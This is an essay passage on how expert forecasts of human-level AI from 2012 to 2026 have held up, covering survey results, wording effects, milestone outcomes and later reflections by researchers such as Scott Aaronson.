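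## How have the forecasts of the period held up, and could they have been better?

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter described their old expectations after giving them up. Two surveys from before anyone had used a general-purpose language model recorded what a larger number of researchers expected, and nobody could revise those guesses afterward.

### The surveys of 2012–2013 and 2016

In November 2012, a month after the Florence workshop, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began writing to four groups of people to ask when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". They coined the term because the existing ones put some researchers off. It meant a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without a major disruption.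 Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported these medians:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
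| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the goal, gave 42% of the replies behind the often-quoted overall date of 2040. The most cited authors, whose date was 2050, are a better guide to the profession, but only 29 of them answered.

Skeptics may also have been less likely to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI for decades, refused to fill in what he called a biased questionnaire and wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied. Three of them answered, and the dates they predicted were not consistently later than the others', but three answers are too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

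The survey whose respondents most resembled the researchers in this history took place in May and June 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey defined the same term more strictly, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of this within 9 years, by 2025, and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

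The stricter definition matters when comparing the two surveys. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 2057 as the answer to the most similar question, while earlier surveys gave dates from 2035 to 2050. The organizers had changed the definition partly because they feared that people had read the old one as a fairly low level of performance. A reader who saw only the dates might conclude that researchers had become more skeptical during four very successful years for their field.

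Grace and colleagues also looked up a sample of the people who had not replied. On average, these people had more citations than the respondents (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6), so senior researchers are somewhat underrepresented. Among the respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted the date a person gave.

### All tasks or all jobs?

A smaller group of respondents in 2016 answered a question about every occupation instead of every task. They estimated when people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2138, 122 years away.

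The two answers conflict. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply would also do surgery better and more cheaply. The date for all jobs should be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier, but it was 77 years later.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that the 2022 and 2023 surveys again found gaps of more than 60 years between the forecasts for tasks and for all jobs. They wrote that they did not know the cause, but offered two possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, before the question about all jobs, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job they thought would be among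 the last to be automated.

The second explanation looks stronger, because thinking about particular jobs seems to have led respondents to give late dates. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected surgery to be automated in 41 years and their own job, AI research, in 124 years. Yet "every task" includes AI research. Someone who pictures the hardest job they know, perhaps their own, will probably give a later date than someone who thinks about machines in general.

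Smaller changes in wording had large effects too. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and the other half estimated the chance for fixed years. The first method gave a date 17 years away, and the second gave one 34 years away. Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, the forecast for all tasks was 30 years among those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years among those with degrees from North America, although both groups published at the same conferences.

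Turning the answers into one date also takes judgment, as Adamczewski noted in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so a few very skeptical people can push the published date later. Suppose three people give a milestone a 50% chance of arriving within 20, 30 and 200 years, respectively. The median answer is 30 years. But at year 30 their curves might be at 70%, 50% and 5%, which average about 42%, so the pooled forecast reaches 50% only some years later.

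Most respondents evidently had no settled date in mind before the survey. They worked one out when asked, and the question affected their answers. The surveys are good evidence that researchers thought in decades and disagreed widely, but weak evidence for any particular year.

### Did researchers dismiss AGI?

Few of the researchers surveyed in this period thought general intelligence impossible, although later accounts often say that the field dismissed it. Only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents said that the chance of a machine able to do most human jobs would never reach 50%. The answers had been very different in 2006, at a Dartmouth conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 participants, 41% said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Part of the difference is due to wording,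 since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a mind.

The description fits better if "dismissed" means that researchers expected a long wait. Their pooled forecast was 2061, when a student who was 25 in 2016 would be 70. Hinton's 2015 estimate of no sooner than 2070 was a little later than that. Legg's estimate was 2025, and the pooled forecast put the chance by that year at only 10%.

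Official reports used a similar time scale. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report in September 2016. The panel that wrote it, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone and including Brooks and Etzioni, considered what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own. A panel member could have accepted these conclusions and still expected human-level machines by 2060.

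The 2016 answers on risk closely resemble what Ng and Selman were saying in public. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. About two thirds said they had given at least a moderate amount of thought to when such AI might arrive. Krueger remembered that most experts he met had not thought much about extinction, but that is a different question, and he was describing an earlier time, before Bostrom's book and AlphaGo.

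Neither survey asked whether people saw their own work as a step toward general intelligence. The closest question was Müller and Bostrom's, which let respondents choose any number of approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%, while 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware, 36% large datasets and 21% logic-based systems. Most respondents therefore did not choose neural networks in the months after AlexNet, although few of them specialized in the subject.

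People in this debate often confuse the date a person forecasts with what that person thinks of a method. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked 25 experts directly whether deep learning could lead to a machine that does as well as an average adult on tests of the abilities that work requires. They disagreed strongly. The optimists pointed to scale, and the pessimists thought further insights were necessary.

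Cremer collected 40 limitations of deep learning from the interviews. She identified five subjects that both sides used to support their views: abstraction, generalization, models of cause and effect, planning, and learning by intervening in the world. She suggested that work on those five might settle the disagreement. One expert thought deep learning was good for well-defined tasks with plenty of labeled data and "isn't going anywhere". Another expected that steady improvements, such as training networks on large collections of program code, would lead to superintelligence.

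Some of the 40 limitations soon looked outdated. One was a weak ability to build and parse sentences using the rules of grammar, and OpenAI published GPT-3 within months of the last interviews. Others, such as poor generalization beyond the training data, are still disputed. So even in 2020, when many more results supported scaling than in 2016, experts who had thought about the question disagreed about whether the method was enough.

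### Six predictions from 2016

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an even chance by 2061, but Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones. They put each one to a few dozen people, and the respondents expected 20 of the 32 within ten years. The table shows six of the milestones, with the median date rounded to the nearest year.

| Milestone | Replies | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
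| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 30 | 2022 | missed |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 36 | 2024 | reached about two years early |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade in high school | 42 | 2026 | reached about three years early |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 27 | 2049 | unsettled |
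| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 2050 | reached more than 20 years early |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 31 | 2059 | proofs reached more than 30 years early |

ChatGPT could write a quicksort program when it appeared in 2022. Its training text contained many such programs, which gave it an advantage over the system the survey described, which saw only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Later results make this advantage less important. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026), the best score on a test of fixing bugs in real software rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year.

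The best-seller question is hard to settle because sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing, and an author who relied on AI may not admit it. The evidence on the Putnam competition is indirect but strong. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for younger students, and by late 2026 AI had proved famous conjectures much harder than any contest problem. The full wording of the last milestone also requires the machine to come up with the theorems itself, and the evidence for that is less clear.

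The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics, and the error persisted in October 2023, when researchers still expected AI to write a best seller about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. They seem to have ranked tasks by how difficult people find them. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a learning program can get a reliable score for a proof, as it can for a game of Go but not for a novel. DeepMind had shown in 2016 how much a program could gain from such a score, so forecasters had this clue at the time.

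The respondents were closer on language. They expected machines to answer easily searchable questions by 2023, to translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, and to answer open-ended factual questions by 2026. These dates were roughly right or a few years too late. But Grace and colleagues had asked about each task separately, as was natural given the literature in 2016, so the respondents had no occasion to predict that one network would learn all of them from the same training. The arrival of such a network mattered more for judging progress toward general intelligence than the date of any single task.

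Some forecasts were too optimistic. Researchers were still waiting for the laundry robot in October 2023. The Decoder reports that a top model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, and few people in 2016 would have expected AI to master that task after olympiad mathematics.

### How the dates have moved

The later surveys used nearly the same questions, so the answers are comparable. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited. The 2023 survey added four more publication venues and had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited. People from the original two conferences answered much like the rest.

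| Pooled forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All jobs, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All jobs, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing all tasks moved one year earlier, although GPT-3 and the scaling laws for Transformers appeared in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release. Hinton and Bengio changed their estimates at the same time, as part of this wider shift. Most researchers apparently changed their minds because of a system they could use themselves, not because of the scaling measurements published three years before.

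The narrower forecasts moved the other way. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of them. This could have happened without researchers becoming more pessimistic. Someone who always thinks a task is about ten years away will give a date seven years later when asked again after seven years, and some of the tasks had not yet been achieved.

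Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 but had not published the results when she described her methods in October 2025. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists and policy researchers. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

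The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, so the overall even-chance date is around 2057. This is close to the 2016 figure for a comparable idea, although the experts had seen ten more years of progress. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was much earlier, 2030, though the participants were volunteers and not a sample of the field.

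A good record over one year doesn't show which of these groups is right. The same project found that its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 and too low on revenue, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Even short-term forecasts can be badly wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

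### Could anyone have known?

By the end of 2016 there was good evidence that scaling up improved results. ImageNet errors had fallen every year, and a reader of Baidu's second speech paper could have calculated that training on ten times as much speech would cut the system's error rate from 8.5% to about 5%. Since 2009, Legg had based his arguments on the growth of computing power, and Sutskever repeatedly told people that networks would keep improving as they got bigger.

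But that calculation predicts only a better transcription program. To forecast from falling error rates that a machine would write essays and prove theorems, a forecaster also had to guess that a network would learn many other abilities by predicting text. The best evidence about that guess was discouraging, because the network Graves trained on Wikipedia in 2013 produced nonsense.

Scott Aaronson has made the most careful case that he could not have foreseen the recent progress in AI. In 2009 he said in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and that superhuman AI might plausibly be thousands of years away. When people on Twitter ridiculed this in 2023, he replied with an essay, *On being wrong about AI*. He concedes there that he was wrong but says that, even with hindsight, he knows of no principle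 that should have led him to predict what happened. He argues that nobody understands deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which scale, and that Yudkowsky had not expected them to come from scaling neural networks either. Ray Kurzweil did expect something like this, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe he had a sound method for reaching them.

Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of learning, went further in a comment under the essay. He wrote that in 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it implied such progress "should have been impossible" with any method in the foreseeable future. An expert in the theory therefore had more reason than an outsider to make the wrong forecast. Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, took a different view of Kurzweil. He found some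 of the predictions wildly optimistic and the reasoning thin, but he increasingly leaned toward trusting them because more of them had come true than of his own.

Aaronson admits one mistake, in the most useful part of the essay. He had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change, and none from those who expected things to stay much the same. He is right to call this a mistake. Suppose someone takes uncertainty about the exponent literally, and considers every order of magnitude from 10 to 10,000 years equally likely. There are three such ranges, so a third of the probability falls within the first 100 years, and about 10% within the first 20. A person who held that view in 2009 should have seen about a one-in-ten chance by 2029, which is a good reason to pay attention, though Aaronson treated it as a reason not to.

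The researchers surveyed in 2016 collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within nine years, at a time when Ng was playing down worries about evil AI. Better forecasting was therefore possible in a limited way. A researcher could have noticed that the answers for tasks and jobs contradicted each other, distrusted any single date, and taken the early end of the range seriously, though nobody had a sound method for predicting GPT-4. In *FAQ*, Grace, the organizer of the surveys, calls the forecasts rough estimates, but adds that governments act on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it.

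Hindsight makes forecasting look easier than it was. If 300 people spread their guesses evenly over the next century, about 15 will name any given five-year period, and if the event happens then, those 15 will seem to have foreseen it. Finding someone who was right about AI is therefore weak evidence that the outcome was foreseeable. Norvig's argument for Kurzweil is better because it rests on many predictions, although people remember a forecaster's successes more easily than the failures.

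Forecasts recalled years later are also subject to selective memory. Aaronson writes that in 2014 he thought somebody should be able to build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet, and that he assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying. He added this point to the essay after publishing it and mentions no record from the time. It may well be true, but a person defending an old mistake has a motive to remember an occasion when he was nearly right. The experts had also done more than he supposed, since Graves had tried a small version of the idea in 2013.

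The people whose memories reach print are mostly those who became famous. Interviewers ask Hinton, Sutskever and Karpathy what they believed in 2012, but nobody has asked the 1,282 researchers who did not answer the 2016 survey. People who forecast general intelligence for 2015 and then left the field have no audience. A recollection that does the speaker no credit deserves more trust than most. When Aaronson asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom, Ernest Davis, who had collected common-sense questions with Marcus, replied that he had not foreseen it in 2010, 2016 or 2019.
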